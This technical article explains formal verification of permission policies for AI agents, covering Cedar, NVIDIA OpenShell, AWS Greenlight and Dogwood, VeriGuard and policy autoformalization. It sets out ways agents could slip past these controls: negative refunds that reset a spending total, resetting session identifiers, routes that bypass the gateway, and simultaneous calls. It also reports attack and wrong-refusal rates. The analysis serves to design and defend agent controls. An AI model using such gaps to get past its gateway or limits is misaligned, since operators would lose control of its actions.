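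Comparing two versions of a policy reveals only where they differ, so it misses errors they share. Both versions of the shop's policy permit a refund of −200 dollars, because −200 satisfies the condition `amount < 500`, and a payment service that doesn't reject negative amounts might carry out that refund as a charge. To find this error, someone has to think to check whether the policy permits amounts below zero.

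The solver checks every request that the schema allows. This is the permissive action model from the refund example, so the results hold for any language model.

### Turning groups into formulas

In the worked example, m was a single true-or-false value. In a real policy, `principal in Role::"manager"` depends on who belongs to which group, and groups can belong to other groups. The solver has to cover every possible arrangement of these memberships, which makes it much harder to translate the policy into formulas.

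*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presents the language, illustrates the problem with the condition "team A is in team B, and team B is in team A". Cedar doesn't allow groups to contain each other in a circle, so this condition is never true. A solver without that information would produce a circular example and report a false alarm. Adding the statement "for every team, that team is not inside itself" would rule out such circles, but statements about every team can push the question into a part of logic where no procedure is guaranteed to finish, and solvers then time out or return "unknown".

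In their solution, the translation states the no-circles requirement only for the users, groups and other objects that the policy refers to, here A and B. A policy refers to only finitely many objects, so the question stays decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches the right answer. The translation is also sound, meaning that if the solver finds no counterexample, none exists, and complete, meaning that any counterexample it finds matches the behaviour of a real request and a real arrangement of groups. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorization language had a translation with all of these properties.

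A solver's raw answer can still contain impossible details. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) asks whether a policy for an online school denies every request. It doesn't, and the solver's counterexample is a course called "Lean 101" in the categories "CS" and "All". The counterexample also places "All" inside itself, which is impossible but doesn't affect the result, so another program removes this cycle and returns a valid request. Torlak proved that this repair always works.

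The formulas also represent evaluation errors and the 64-bit limit on numbers. A solver checking whether any refund above 500 dollars gets through could therefore find the overflow in the policy written in cents. A translation that used unbounded integers, as the short query above does, would miss it.

The queries are fast enough for developers to run at every edit. In the 2024 evaluation, translating and solving a query took 75 milliseconds on average. On eight example applications, Torlak's tool took less than 20 milliseconds to generate a query and less than 40 to solve it. It found possible mistakes in the policies of three of the applications.

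### What AWS proved about Cedar and what it tested

All of this assumes that Cedar behaves as its description says. AWS has two versions of Cedar's core, a model written in the proof language Lean and production code written in Rust. Disselkoen and colleagues report 1,673 lines for the model and 15,693 for the production code, which is longer because it also has to be fast, read policy files and print helpful error messages.

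The proofs are about the model. Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties of it, in 5,714 lines of Lean. They include the following:

- If any forbid applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If no permit applies, Cedar denies the request.
- Changing the order of the policies, or repeating one, doesn't change the decision.
- Leaving out policies that Cedar's selection step considers irrelevant to a request doesn't change the decision either.
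- A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error.
- Every evaluation ends.

The work exposed four bugs in the validator. One could make it run forever on certain inputs, and random testing had missed this bug because such inputs are extremely rare.

Nobody has proved that the Rust code matches the model. The team compares the two by differential random testing, in which a program generates millions of policies, requests and sets of users, runs them through both versions and looks for different answers. At the time of the paper, each test ran for six hours a day. Together with random tests of the Rust code on its own, this uncovered 21 bugs. In one case, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, since "length" can mean bytes or characters. The team concluded that the length feature would confuse users too and dropped it.

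Disselkoen and colleagues also list bugs that the random tests missed, all of which the team has since fixed. The most worrying one for a policy author was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. The generator never produced an input that exposed it. With a bug like that, the running system can give a large refund to someone who isn't a manager, even after a solver has correctly proved that the policy allows only managers to get one.

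The team considered closing this gap with a proof. Running the Lean version in production would have meant writing all of Cedar in a language few developers know, and tracing some failures through the C code that Lean generates. In 2024 the tools for verifying Rust directly couldn't handle much of its standard library. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the software verification company Runtime Verification, describe the same trade-off in *The proof is in the spec*: random comparison catches some translation errors with little effort but doesn't prove that a program and its model are equivalent.

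In 2024, Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the translation into formulas is sound and complete. The 2025 toolkit included proofs checked by Lean. Torlak later extended these to cover complete analyses, including the step that turns a solver's answer back into a valid request. Modelling and proving five analyses used by an AWS service took one working day, and the proofs exposed subtle bugs in the parts of the translation that simplify formulas and handle errors. The service's developers test their production code against the proved versions. The proofs still assume that the solver itself is correct.

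AWS says its proof ensures that analysis results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". The proof connects the formulas to the Lean model, and testing connects the model to the production code, so the claim is stronger than the evidence. The whole chain looks like this:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cedar's rules have the listed properties | Proof about the Lean model |
| The formulas mean the same as the policies | Proof about the Lean model |
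| The solver's `unsat` is correct | Trusted |
| The Rust code decides as the model does | Random testing |
| The Rust code reads policy files correctly | Random testing, with no model to compare against |
| The gateway builds the right request and obeys the decision | Outside Cedar's proofs and tests |

This is more evidence than most security software has, and the tested links are probably reliable for common policies, but everything specific to agents is in the last link.

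### Permission changes in NVIDIA OpenShell

A shop can settle its refund policy before the agent starts, but this is harder for an agent that works for hours on a software project. NVIDIA (2026) describes agents that download code, build new tools and ask for additional privileges as they work. The sandbox protects very little if the operator grants everything in advance, but a person who has to approve every request will soon stop reading them closely, which AWS calls approval fatigue. Watson (2026) starts from the same difficulty in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, arguing that permission review fails at the scale of agents.

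OpenShell runs the agent in a sandbox that restricts its access to files and other programs. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests against a policy. NVIDIA says the supervisor can let the agent read from an online service but not write to it, and that it keeps real passwords and keys away from the agent, inserting them only after a request has passed the checks. A gateway manages the policies of many sandboxes. The last component, the policy prover, analyses what a policy permits.

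The prover's basic question is one of containment. The organisation defines a ceiling, which is the most that any agent of this kind may ever do. Write C(r) for "the proposed policy allows action r" and K(r) for "the ceiling allows action r". The solver looks for an action that satisfies

C(r) ∧ ¬K(r).

If the solver finds no such action, the proposed policy stays within the ceiling. Any action it does find is a concrete example of something the proposed policy would allow beyond the ceiling. The formula has the same form as the one for the manager's refund, with the ceiling in place of the old policy.

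Suppose a coding agent may read from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and now has to upload notes for a new release. Reading uses GET web requests and uploading uses PUT requests, and the ceiling allows both. The agent proposes a rule that lets the program `curl` send any type of request to GitHub, and explains that it needs to upload release notes. The explanation is true, but the solver returns a counterexample, a DELETE request, which the ceiling does not allow. If the agent narrows its proposal to GET and PUT, the query becomes unsatisfiable. A second query, with the agent's current policy in place of the ceiling, would return PUT, the only new request type. A reviewer can then decide whether the agent should be able to upload to GitHub without decoding the rule or trusting the agent's explanation.

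Watson relates the method to earlier AWS work on permissions for rented servers, user accounts and file storage, and explains it with Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Watson says more specialised questions can be written as further formulas over the same encoding. A useful one is whether any program in the sandbox can both read private files and contact an outside server, because each permission may be within the ceiling while the combination allows a leak.

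OpenShell's policies were YAML settings files before the change to Cedar. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons for the change: comparison between Cedar policies is decidable, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a route to temporal policies, which are rules about the order of events. The first reason matters most for the prover, because if a solver times out while an agent is waiting for a permission, the decision is left to a tired human or a default. In November 2026 Raman still listed the prover and temporal policies as planned work, so the prover's move to Cedar was probably unfinished.

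NVIDIA claims only that the prover checks the permissions a policy grants. The supervisor and the sandbox enforce them. If enforcement works, a successful containment proof holds however the agent behaves and however often it asks for more permissions. The proof doesn't show that the ceiling is sensible or stop the agent from misusing a permission it has. For example, the agent could use the PUT request meant for uploading release notes to upload a customer database.

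The encoding has to describe correctly what each permission makes possible. An agent can change a GitHub project through web requests or with `git`, which uses a different route. If the encoding treats "may contact GitHub with `git`" as read-only permission, it under-approximates what the agent can do, and the prover can report that the agent cannot change the project when it can.

### What a check of single requests misses

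Cedar evaluates each request separately. Two refunds of 450 dollars for the same order are two requests, and the shop's policy allows both. A rule such as "send no email to outsiders after reading customer records" can't be written as a condition on the email request alone, because that request is the same whether or not the agent has read the records.

A gateway can partly solve this by adding a summary of earlier calls to the context. If it keeps a running total of the refunds for each order, the policy can require that the total plus the new amount stays below 500 dollars. A solver can then prove that no permitted refund brings the recorded total to 500 or more. But the total is an unknown value in that proof, and ordinary software outside the policy has to keep it correct. If two 450-dollar refund calls for the same order arrive together, and the gateway reads the total for both before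 recording either, it checks both against a total of zero and the shop pays out 900 dollars.

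## AWS Greenlight and rules over sequences of tool calls

Cedar's analysis covers only single requests, but a rule that stops two $450 refunds for one purchase has to take earlier calls into account. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language for such rules. On 1 December it announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts rules for an agent, analyses them with automated reasoning and sends them to a gateway that enforces them. According to *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, AWS says Greenlight checks every possible order of tool calls.

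### From company documents to enforced rules

A developer starts Greenlight inside a coding assistant, such as Claude Code, by typing "govern my agent". At first the agent has no access to any tool or network destination, and the team decides what to allow. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the steps that follow:

1. The team selects source material, which can include procedures, security standards, business data and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it.
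2. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
3. Before accepting a proposed change, the team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls it would block.
4. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both check calls outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't change the rules.
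5. Later, the team can supply records of recent activity. Greenlight proposes updates, and the team approves or rejects them.

Only the second step involves proof. Suppose one of the shop's documents allows automatic refunds within 30 days of delivery, and another sends every refund of 500 dollars or more to a manager. A solver looking for a request that the two rules treat differently would return something like a 600-dollar refund requested 10 days after delivery. An agent can also reach an unapproved resource through an approved tool. For example, the refund agent may have no direct access to card numbers but may be able to call a reporting tool that can read them.

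Greenlight uses logs in three of the five steps. AWS says that in the drafting step they reveal rules nobody wrote down (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). If the refund agent has always asked for a photo of the damage before paying, Greenlight could propose making the photo a requirement. But if the agent has routinely paid without one, its logs support a rule that allows this, so someone still has to decide whether the logged behaviour was right.

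Replaying recorded calls is a good way to find rules that are too strict. If the shop considers lowering its limit to 300 dollars, the replay lists every past refund that the new limit would have stopped. Replaying calls is much less useful for finding rules that are too loose. If no customer has ever asked for two refunds on one order, a cap on the total blocks nothing in the replay, and the team may conclude that the cap is unnecessary. Logs also can't show that an action is impossible.

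CBINEWS reports that AWS expects the updates in the last step to reduce the number of cases that need a human. Each accepted update changes the rules that the solver analysed, so the analysis has to run again. The updates also give people more approvals to read carefully.

### A refund rule that uses earlier calls

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, and nothing compares their total with the budget. In another case, an agent looks up a customer's account and then sends money to a different account number. Every call passes its own check. To catch the wrong account, a rule has to compare a value in the current call with the result of an earlier one.

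Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on what has already happened. As InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains, the interpreter evaluates such a condition against a record of events and puts the result into the context of the request. Cedar then decides as usual. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so the shop can keep its rule permitting refunds below 500 dollars and add a cap on the total for each order. The version below adapts a cap on bank transfers from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*:

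```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (requested: Long). (
    (sum amt for (amt: Long), (moment: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        Action::"refund"::request{
          input.order: context.input.order,
          input.amount: amt } && tp(moment)
      )
    )) == requested && requested >= 500
  )
};
```

The part beginning `formerly within 24h` selects refund requests for the same order from the past 24 hours, including the current request, and `sum` adds up their amounts. The variable `moment` identifies when each request arrived, presumably so that two requests for 450 dollars are counted separately. If the total reaches 500, the gateway refuses the call.

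| Request | Total of requests | Decision | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 dollars | 450 | Allow | 450 |
| 450 dollars | 900 | Refuse | 450 |
| 40 dollars | 940 | Refuse | 450 |

The rule stops the second refund, but it also stops the third, which would have brought total payments to only 490 dollars. The refused request still counts because Dogwood records every attempt as a request event. The shop could instead add up response events, which record completed calls, and then add the current amount. The third refund, for 40 dollars, would then go through.

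But if a policy counts responses, simultaneous calls can still exceed its limit. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, three transfers of 2,000 dollars sent together all pass a cap of 5,000, because none has finished when the gateway checks them. Changing one word in the policy, so that it counts requests instead, makes the gateway refuse the third transfer.

Even the safer version of the shop's rule has gaps. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the gateway's documentation on these rules, the history covers one session, and a new session starts with an empty history. A customer who gets 450 dollars in one conversation can get another 450 in the next. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and if the agent can influence that choice, it can reset its own limit. The time window can't exceed 24 hours, so older refunds don't count toward the total. When an administrator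 adds or updates one of these rules, the gateway ends the open sessions, and the totals restart from zero.

A cap for the lifetime of an order therefore needs a running total stored elsewhere, for example in the payment database. AWS says Dogwood cannot enforce some rules however they are worded, including a limit across all of a customer's concurrent sessions. The service also allows only 25 rules with memory per policy engine. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies, though many may concern single calls. It is unclear whether Greenlight writes its rules in Dogwood, so some of these limits may not apply to it.

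### What checking every order of calls means

An agent with ten tools can make 20 calls in 10^20 different orders, even before counting the possible arguments. No program can try them all, but a solver can treat the calls as unknowns. For two refunds a₁ and a₂ under the original limit, the question is whether any values satisfy

a₁ < 500 ∧ a₂ < 500 ∧ a₁ + a₂ ≥ 500.

Without a cap on the total, refunds of 450 and 450 satisfy the formula. With the cap, the gateway allows the second refund only if a₁ + a₂ < 500. This contradicts the last part of the formula, so the solver returns `unsat`.

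That result covers two calls. One way to cover any number is induction, which needs a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every possible call. Leave aside the session and time limits, and write S for the total of all requests on an order and P for the money actually paid. The statement is that P ≤ S and P < 500. At the start both totals are zero. When a request for amount a arrives, S becomes S + a, and there are two cases:

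- If the gateway allows the refund and the money goes out, P becomes P + a. That is at most S + a, which the gateway has just found to be below 500.
- If the gateway refuses, or the payment service rejects the refund, P doesn't change. S has grown by a, so P is still at most S.

A solver can check this by looking for a single call that changes the statement from true to false. If there is none, the limit holds after any number of refunds, even with other calls in between. Those other calls don't change either total, as long as no other tool pays out money.

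Here the solver would find one, because the second case assumes that a isn't negative. Suppose the agent refunds 450 dollars and then requests a refund of −450. The gateway allows it, because the total falls to zero. The payment service rejects the negative amount, so no money comes back. The agent can then request another 450, which brings the total back to 450, although the customer has received 900 dollars. A rule forbidding negative refunds doesn't solve the problem, because a refused request still counts towards the total. The sum has to leave out negative amounts. Replaying old logs would reveal this problem only if the agent had already tried it.

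AWS's example rules for a bank each look sensible but can combine badly. One permits refunds of up to 2,500 dollars during business hours. Another requires a supervisor's approval, no more than 30 minutes old, for any refund above 500 dollars. A third allows at most three refund attempts per account in an hour. The approval specifies a charge but no amount, and it remains valid after a refund until it expires. With one approval, the agent can therefore refund 2,500 dollars three times against the same charge, for a total of 7,500 dollars, unless the refund tool rejects repeats. Each rule matches the sentence that AWS translated, so finding this problem requires analysing the rules together.

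It isn't clear how Greenlight does this kind of analysis. InfoQ reports that in August AWS said Cedar's formal analysis isn't available for policies with conditions on earlier events, and that this was why it made Dogwood a separate language. Four months later AWS was offering analysis of every order of calls. AWS may have developed a method for a restricted class of rules, or Greenlight may represent its rules in some other way.

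Dogwood builds on first-order temporal logic, which can describe both the order of events and the values in them. No procedure can always decide whether a formula in the full logic is satisfiable. Greenlight can avoid some of this problem by restricting its rules, but any tool that accepts very expressive rules must sometimes give no answer.

### The assumptions behind a result

Greenlight proves a set of rules correct relative to a description of the agent's tools. Its action model appears to be every sequence of calls to those tools, which over-approximates the language model's choices. The tool description comes from the team's configuration and the tools' interfaces. It under-approximates what the agent can do wherever a tool has an unlisted effect or the agent has another route to the same system.

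Frank Dickson, principal analyst at Dickson Research, praises AWS for publishing a limitations page that lists the assumptions behind each kind of result. The left column below follows Dickson's account of AWS's documentation, as CBINEWS reports it, not AWS's wording. The right column applies each point to the refund shop.

| Assumption or limit | How the shop's guarantee could fail |
|---|---|
| Tools report truthfully what they did | An identity check returns "verified" for an impostor, and the gateway allows the refund |
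| The permission check covers the runtime and gateway that the team named | The agent can also reach an older gateway that has no refund limit |
| The analysis knows who is a manager only if a rule or a tool call provides this | The agent's own request says that a manager approved the refund |
| A rule about one spelling of a value doesn't cover another | The shop blocks refunds to "Acme Ltd", and the agent enters "ACME Limited" |
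| Results depend on how numbers round | A refund of 499.996 dollars passes the check, and the payment service rounds it up to 500 |
| Some checks are inconclusive | The team treats "no violation found" as "no violation possible" |

AWS's documentation for the AgentCore gateway, a separate product, supports parts of this account. AWS says enforcement applies to the tool traffic that passes through the gateway. According to AWS's *Limitations*, fractional numbers in policies can have up to four decimal places. Rules with memory don't cover calls between a gateway and a target in another AWS account or region. If a request passes through a company's own servers, those servers have to forward a token that links the request to the session.

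The limit to a named gateway is probably the most serious, because the customer has to establish complete mediation separately. A solver can show that the refund tool is safe behind one gateway, but the shop still has to find every other place where the agent could use the payment service's password.

Dickson advises reading each result of the form "verified, provided that ..." as a list of things still to check. New rules should first run in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, and each rule should have a named owner. Until the rules are trusted, a person should remain involved in any irreversible action.

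Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Info-Tech, asks what happens when an agent attempts something no rule covers. By default, Greenlight's gateway blocks any tool the team hasn't approved, but an approved tool used in an unforeseen situation is harder to handle. For example, if the agent sends $499 refunds for a thousand different orders in one night, every call satisfies both the limit per refund and the cap per order. Bellamkonda also doubts that rules such as "use good judgment with upset customers" can work without a human to interpret them, and notes that AWS has published no terms for moving policies to another vendor. CBINEWS published no reply from AWS to either analyst.

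### Claims of certainty

AWS's executives claim more for the service than these limits allow. Matt Garman, the company's chief executive, said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is reasonable for calls that pass through the gateway, if the assumptions in the table hold. But a language model can misinterpret the company's documents when it drafts the rules. Dickson also objects that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one.

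Preethi C N, who directs AgentCore, says in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) that customers get "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". This consistency doesn't depend on a proof, because an ordinary program that compares an amount with 500 also gives the same answer every time. The proof adds knowledge about the rules, for example that no combination of permitted calls exceeds the cap.

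Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026) reports AWS's argument that a policy shown to hold in one scenario will hold in any situation, so companies need to test each rule only once. A proof covers every case in the model together rather than extending one successful case to the others, and it may no longer apply if the team adds a tool or changes a rule.

In an interview reported by Faye (2026) in *AWS executives*, Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, made the boldest claim about Greenlight, that it suggested a rule against stranding any airline passenger and then proved it. The airline in his example handles 100,000 rebookings a day, so an error rate of 1 percent could strand 1,000 travellers.

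Taken literally, this means that everyone who loses a flight eventually gets another, which is a liveness property. A gateway can't enforce it, and no rule can guarantee that a seat is available. A similar safety property is that the agent never gives up a passenger's seat before the airline has confirmed a new one. A gateway can enforce that, and a solver can prove that no sequence of permitted calls breaks it, assuming that the booking system reports confirmations correctly. The airline would then know that its agent never strands a passenger by cancelling too early, but the agent could still leave a passenger stranded, without breaking any rule, by doing nothing after a storm cancels the flight.

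AWS probably proved something like the safety version, because properties about what must eventually happen were still on Dogwood's list of future work in August. To know how many of the 1,000 travellers the rule would help, the airline would have to count how many of its errors are early cancellations.

### Garman's argument about small errors

Garman's case for Greenlight starts from a calculation about long tasks. In the keynote he said that an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps gives "about a 35% success rate", Mzekandaba reports. If p is the chance of an error at each step and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − p)^n. Here that is

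0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368,

or about 37 percent. The difference from Garman's figure is small, but the assumption of independence matters a great deal. An average of one error per 1,000 steps could mean that every run contains exactly one error, in which case none succeeds. It could also mean that one run in 50 goes badly wrong, with errors in 5 percent of its steps, while the others are perfect. The success rate would then be 98 percent. Real agents' errors are likely to cluster to some extent, because a misunderstanding early in a task affects many later steps.

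The calculation also treats every error as fatal. An agent that notices a failed call and tries again can still finish the task.

Garman's argument supports a gateway only for errors that break a rule. The gateway would allow a 200-dollar refund to the wrong customer, for example, because the amount is within the limit. If 90 percent of errors are rule violations and the agent always recovers when the gateway refuses a call, the remaining error rate is 0.01 percent per step and about 90 percent of runs succeed. If only half the errors are violations, 61 percent of runs succeed. According to Millward, Morgan Stanley also expects Greenlight to reduce errors in tasks with many steps. The size of the reduction depends on what share of errors break a rule and how often the agent recovers from a refusal, which a company has to measure for its own agents.

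The agent also isn't guaranteed to recover after the gateway refuses a call. If it gives up every time, the success rate stays at 37 percent. The gateway has then prevented the forbidden actions, but a person still has to finish the customers' tasks that stopped halfway.

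## Turning a written policy into formal rules

Cedar's and Greenlight's analyses both start from rules that are already formal. Before that, a person or a language model has to turn sentences from a handbook into conditions on tool calls. This step can't be proved correct, because a proof relates statements with exact meanings, and a sentence in ordinary language doesn't have an exact meaning. An engineer could write down an exact meaning for the sentence and prove that the formal rule matches it, but that would be another translation that someone would have to check.

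*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method in which language models translate a program and its requirements into a language designed for proofs. The paper warns against treating the result as end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally proved that all the translations are correct. It uses the weaker term "formal program reasoning" instead.

Weaker checks are still possible. Software can test whether the formal rules contradict each other and whether two translations of the policy agree, and people can judge the results the rules give for particular requests.

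### One sentence, two rules

Suppose a shop's entire refund policy is "refund loyal customers promptly". One translator takes "loyal" to mean someone who has been a customer for at least two years:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.years_as_customer >= 2 };
```

Another takes it to mean someone who buys often:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
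when { context.orders_last_year >= 10 };
```

A customer who joined six years ago and placed one order in the past year asks for 80 dollars back. The rule about years permits the refund and the rule about orders refuses it. The kind of query that compared the two versions of the manager's policy finds such a request. With y for the years and n for the number of orders, the solver looks for values that satisfy

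y ≥ 2 ∧ ¬(n ≥ 10)

and returns, for example, y = 6 and n = 1. It can't determine which rule is right, because nothing in the formula represents what the shop's owner meant by "loyal". Each rule also passes Cedar's own checks, since it fits the schema and some requests satisfy it.

Both translations leave out the word "promptly". It might mean that the agent shouldn't wait for the goods to come back, which a rule about refund calls can express, or that the money must arrive within three days, which no gateway can enforce. Both translations also refuse every customer who isn't loyal, because Cedar denies by default, but the written sentence doesn't mention those customers.

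### VeriGuard's proof compares code with constraints

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that uses a language model to write the checks for an agent, starting from a security request in ordinary language and a description of the agent.

1. The language model writes a policy function in Python that decides whether to allow an action. It also writes constraints, which state what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards.
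2. A validator looks for ambiguities and puts questions to the user. If no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible reading itself.
3. The system generates test cases and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the error report goes back to the model, which revises the function or the constraints.

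Nagini proves statements of the form {C_pre} p {C_post}: if the conditions C_pre are true when the function p starts, the conditions C_post are true when it ends. For the loyal customers, the language model might write a function that allows a refund after two years, with the constraint "if the function allowed the refund, the customer joined at least two years ago". Nagini would prove this, and the proof would be valid even if the owner had meant customers who place ten orders a year, because Nagini checks the function against a constraint that the language model also wrote, not against the owner's sentence.

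The comparison can still catch slips, such as a forgotten branch or a ">" that should be "≥". It would catch more if the model wrote the function and the constraints independently. But in later rounds, the model receives the previous version of the function when it writes the constraints, so a mistake in the function can carry over to the constraints. The loop can also end in a successful proof because the model weakened a constraint.

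At run time, a language model is used again to extract the function's arguments, such as the recipients of an email, from the agent's instructions, output and context. The extraction prompt includes an example in which the agent has to write to alex@example.com and to a person identified only by name, "Dona Jhonson". The extracted list in the example contains dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the text. A verified function that allows only company addresses would then check this guessed address, while the agent might write to a different one. AgentCore's gateway avoids this problem by reading the arguments from the tool call itself.

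Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten settings such as finance and commerce. Without a defence, an average of 50 to 64 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's language model. VeriGuard stopped every attack, but so did a simpler guard that only asks a language model whether an action complies with the policy.

The guards differed in how much legitimate work the agents finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 67 percent of its tasks with VeriGuard and 52 percent with the simpler guard, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 85 and 68 percent. Some of this advantage probably arises because VeriGuard identifies the rule an agent has broken and prompts it to make a new plan. When VeriGuard only blocked the offending tool call, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 45 percent of its tasks. Adding this feedback raised the rate to 63 percent.

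The team also added the components one at a time. The generated policy alone cut the average attack success rate from 53.5 percent to about 10 percent, and the rate reached zero before the team added formal verification. The benchmark therefore does not measure how much formal verification contributes to security.

Two other benchmarks test access rules. On the first, which asks who may see which hospital records, VeriGuard made the right decision every time, against 81 percent for hard-coded rules. On the second, which covers forbidden activities on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o stopped 99 percent of forbidden actions, but about 9 percent of its refusals were wrong. AGrail, a guard that relies on a language model's judgement and a growing memory of past checks, was more accurate on this benchmark, at 98.4 percent against VeriGuard's 95.1. A function that satisfies its constraints can still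 make the wrong decision if the constraints or the extracted arguments are wrong. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of the verification depends on the user checking the constraints by hand.

### From an agent's instructions to Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the company's policy documents into Cedar. An ordinary program derives the Cedar schema from the tool descriptions, so the language model cannot invent a tool or an argument. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts policies, and two critics review them.

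The "hard critic" runs Cedar's own checks for syntax, schema errors, conflicts and rules without effect, and returns any errors to the model that drafted the policies for up to three further attempts. The "soft critic" uses Gemini 2.5 Flash in two steps to judge whether the policies match the original text. Only the soft critic makes this comparison, and it can misread the text in the same way as the drafting model.

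Mondl and colleagues evaluated their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had already written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark with help from GPT-5.2 and had coded checks for 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues put the same policy through their pipeline, then replayed recorded agent runs to see which runs the Cedar rules would have blocked.

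| Recorded runs | Broke one of the 23 hand-coded rules | Blocked by the Cedar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, raw web requests | 39% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary tasks, typed tools | 23% | 57.7% |
| Ordinary tasks, typed tools and hand-coded checks | 0% | 55.7% |
| Adversarial tasks, raw web requests | 78% | 72% |
| Adversarial tasks, typed tools | 62% | 82% |
| Adversarial tasks, typed tools and hand-coded checks | 0% | 85.7% |

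The paper says the Cedar figure is consistently higher and attributes this to broader coverage of the policy, but the figure is lower in both rows with raw web requests. Broader coverage could plausibly explain the other rows, but so could incorrect blocks. Among the ordinary runs with hand-coded checks, 86 tried to change a record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of them, while a single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked all 86.

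The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any change. Both requirements are in the written policy, so many of the blocks may be right. But the evaluation measures how much the rules block, and nobody checked the blocks against the policy. The Cedar rules also include constraints that Claude Opus 4.7 copied from the code for Hong and colleagues' tools because the policy text didn't contain them. The figures therefore don't measure the translation by itself.

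The published rules tell us more about translation than the block rates do. The written policy tells the agent to retrieve only what is needed. The Cedar rule forbids requests for more than 50 records at once. According to a comment in the code, legitimate queries in the recorded runs were typically for 10 or fewer. The limit is sensible, but the number isn't in the policy, and the rule still allows an agent that needs one record to fetch 50.

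Another rule concerns "stat" orders, which hospital staff have to carry out immediately. The written policy allows them if the user asks for one, but a Cedar rule blocked them all until Mondl and colleagues replaced it. The hard critic cannot detect this kind of mistake, because a ban on all stat orders fits the schema and needn't conflict with any other rule.

Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules. They cover matters that can't be checked from tool calls, such as how the agent presents itself and frames its clinical reasoning.

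### Several translations and the "ambiguous" verdict

A system can check for translation errors by making several translations and seeing whether they agree. AWS does this in Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The service examines statements rather than tool calls. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it reports its findings but blocks nothing, so the surrounding application has to act on them.

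Language models translate the policy document into formal rules once, in advance, and people can review the result. For each conversation, language models then translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission policy. Admission costs 50 dollars, or 37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 percent off. A 10 percent tax applies to the final expense. A senior with 35.40 dollars asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

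Without credits, the visit costs (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = 35.75 dollars, which is too much. With credits, the price before tax is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = 38.125 dollars. The senior can cover 15 dollars of that with credits that cost 9 dollars, so the total is (23.125 + 9) × 1.1 ≈ 35.34 dollars. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable" and one scenario for each outcome. "Satisfiable" means that the chatbot's answer is consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the wrong answer.

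AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the solver's step mathematically sound "if the translation is correct" and warns that the translation into logic may contain errors. Several language models therefore translate each conversation independently, and the solver compares the meaning of their translations, so formulas that look different but are logically equivalent count as agreement. The confidence score is the share of translations that support a given reading. In the version that An and colleagues describe, all three translations must agree by default, or the service returns the verdict "translation ambiguous".

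That verdict comes with up to two competing readings and scenarios in which the readings lead to different results. In one example from AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, an employee mentions "2 years" of service. One translation sets the variable `tenureMonths` to 24 and another sets it to 2. The policy's author can then add to the variable's description that years must be converted to months. If the text itself is unclear, the application can ask the user what they meant.

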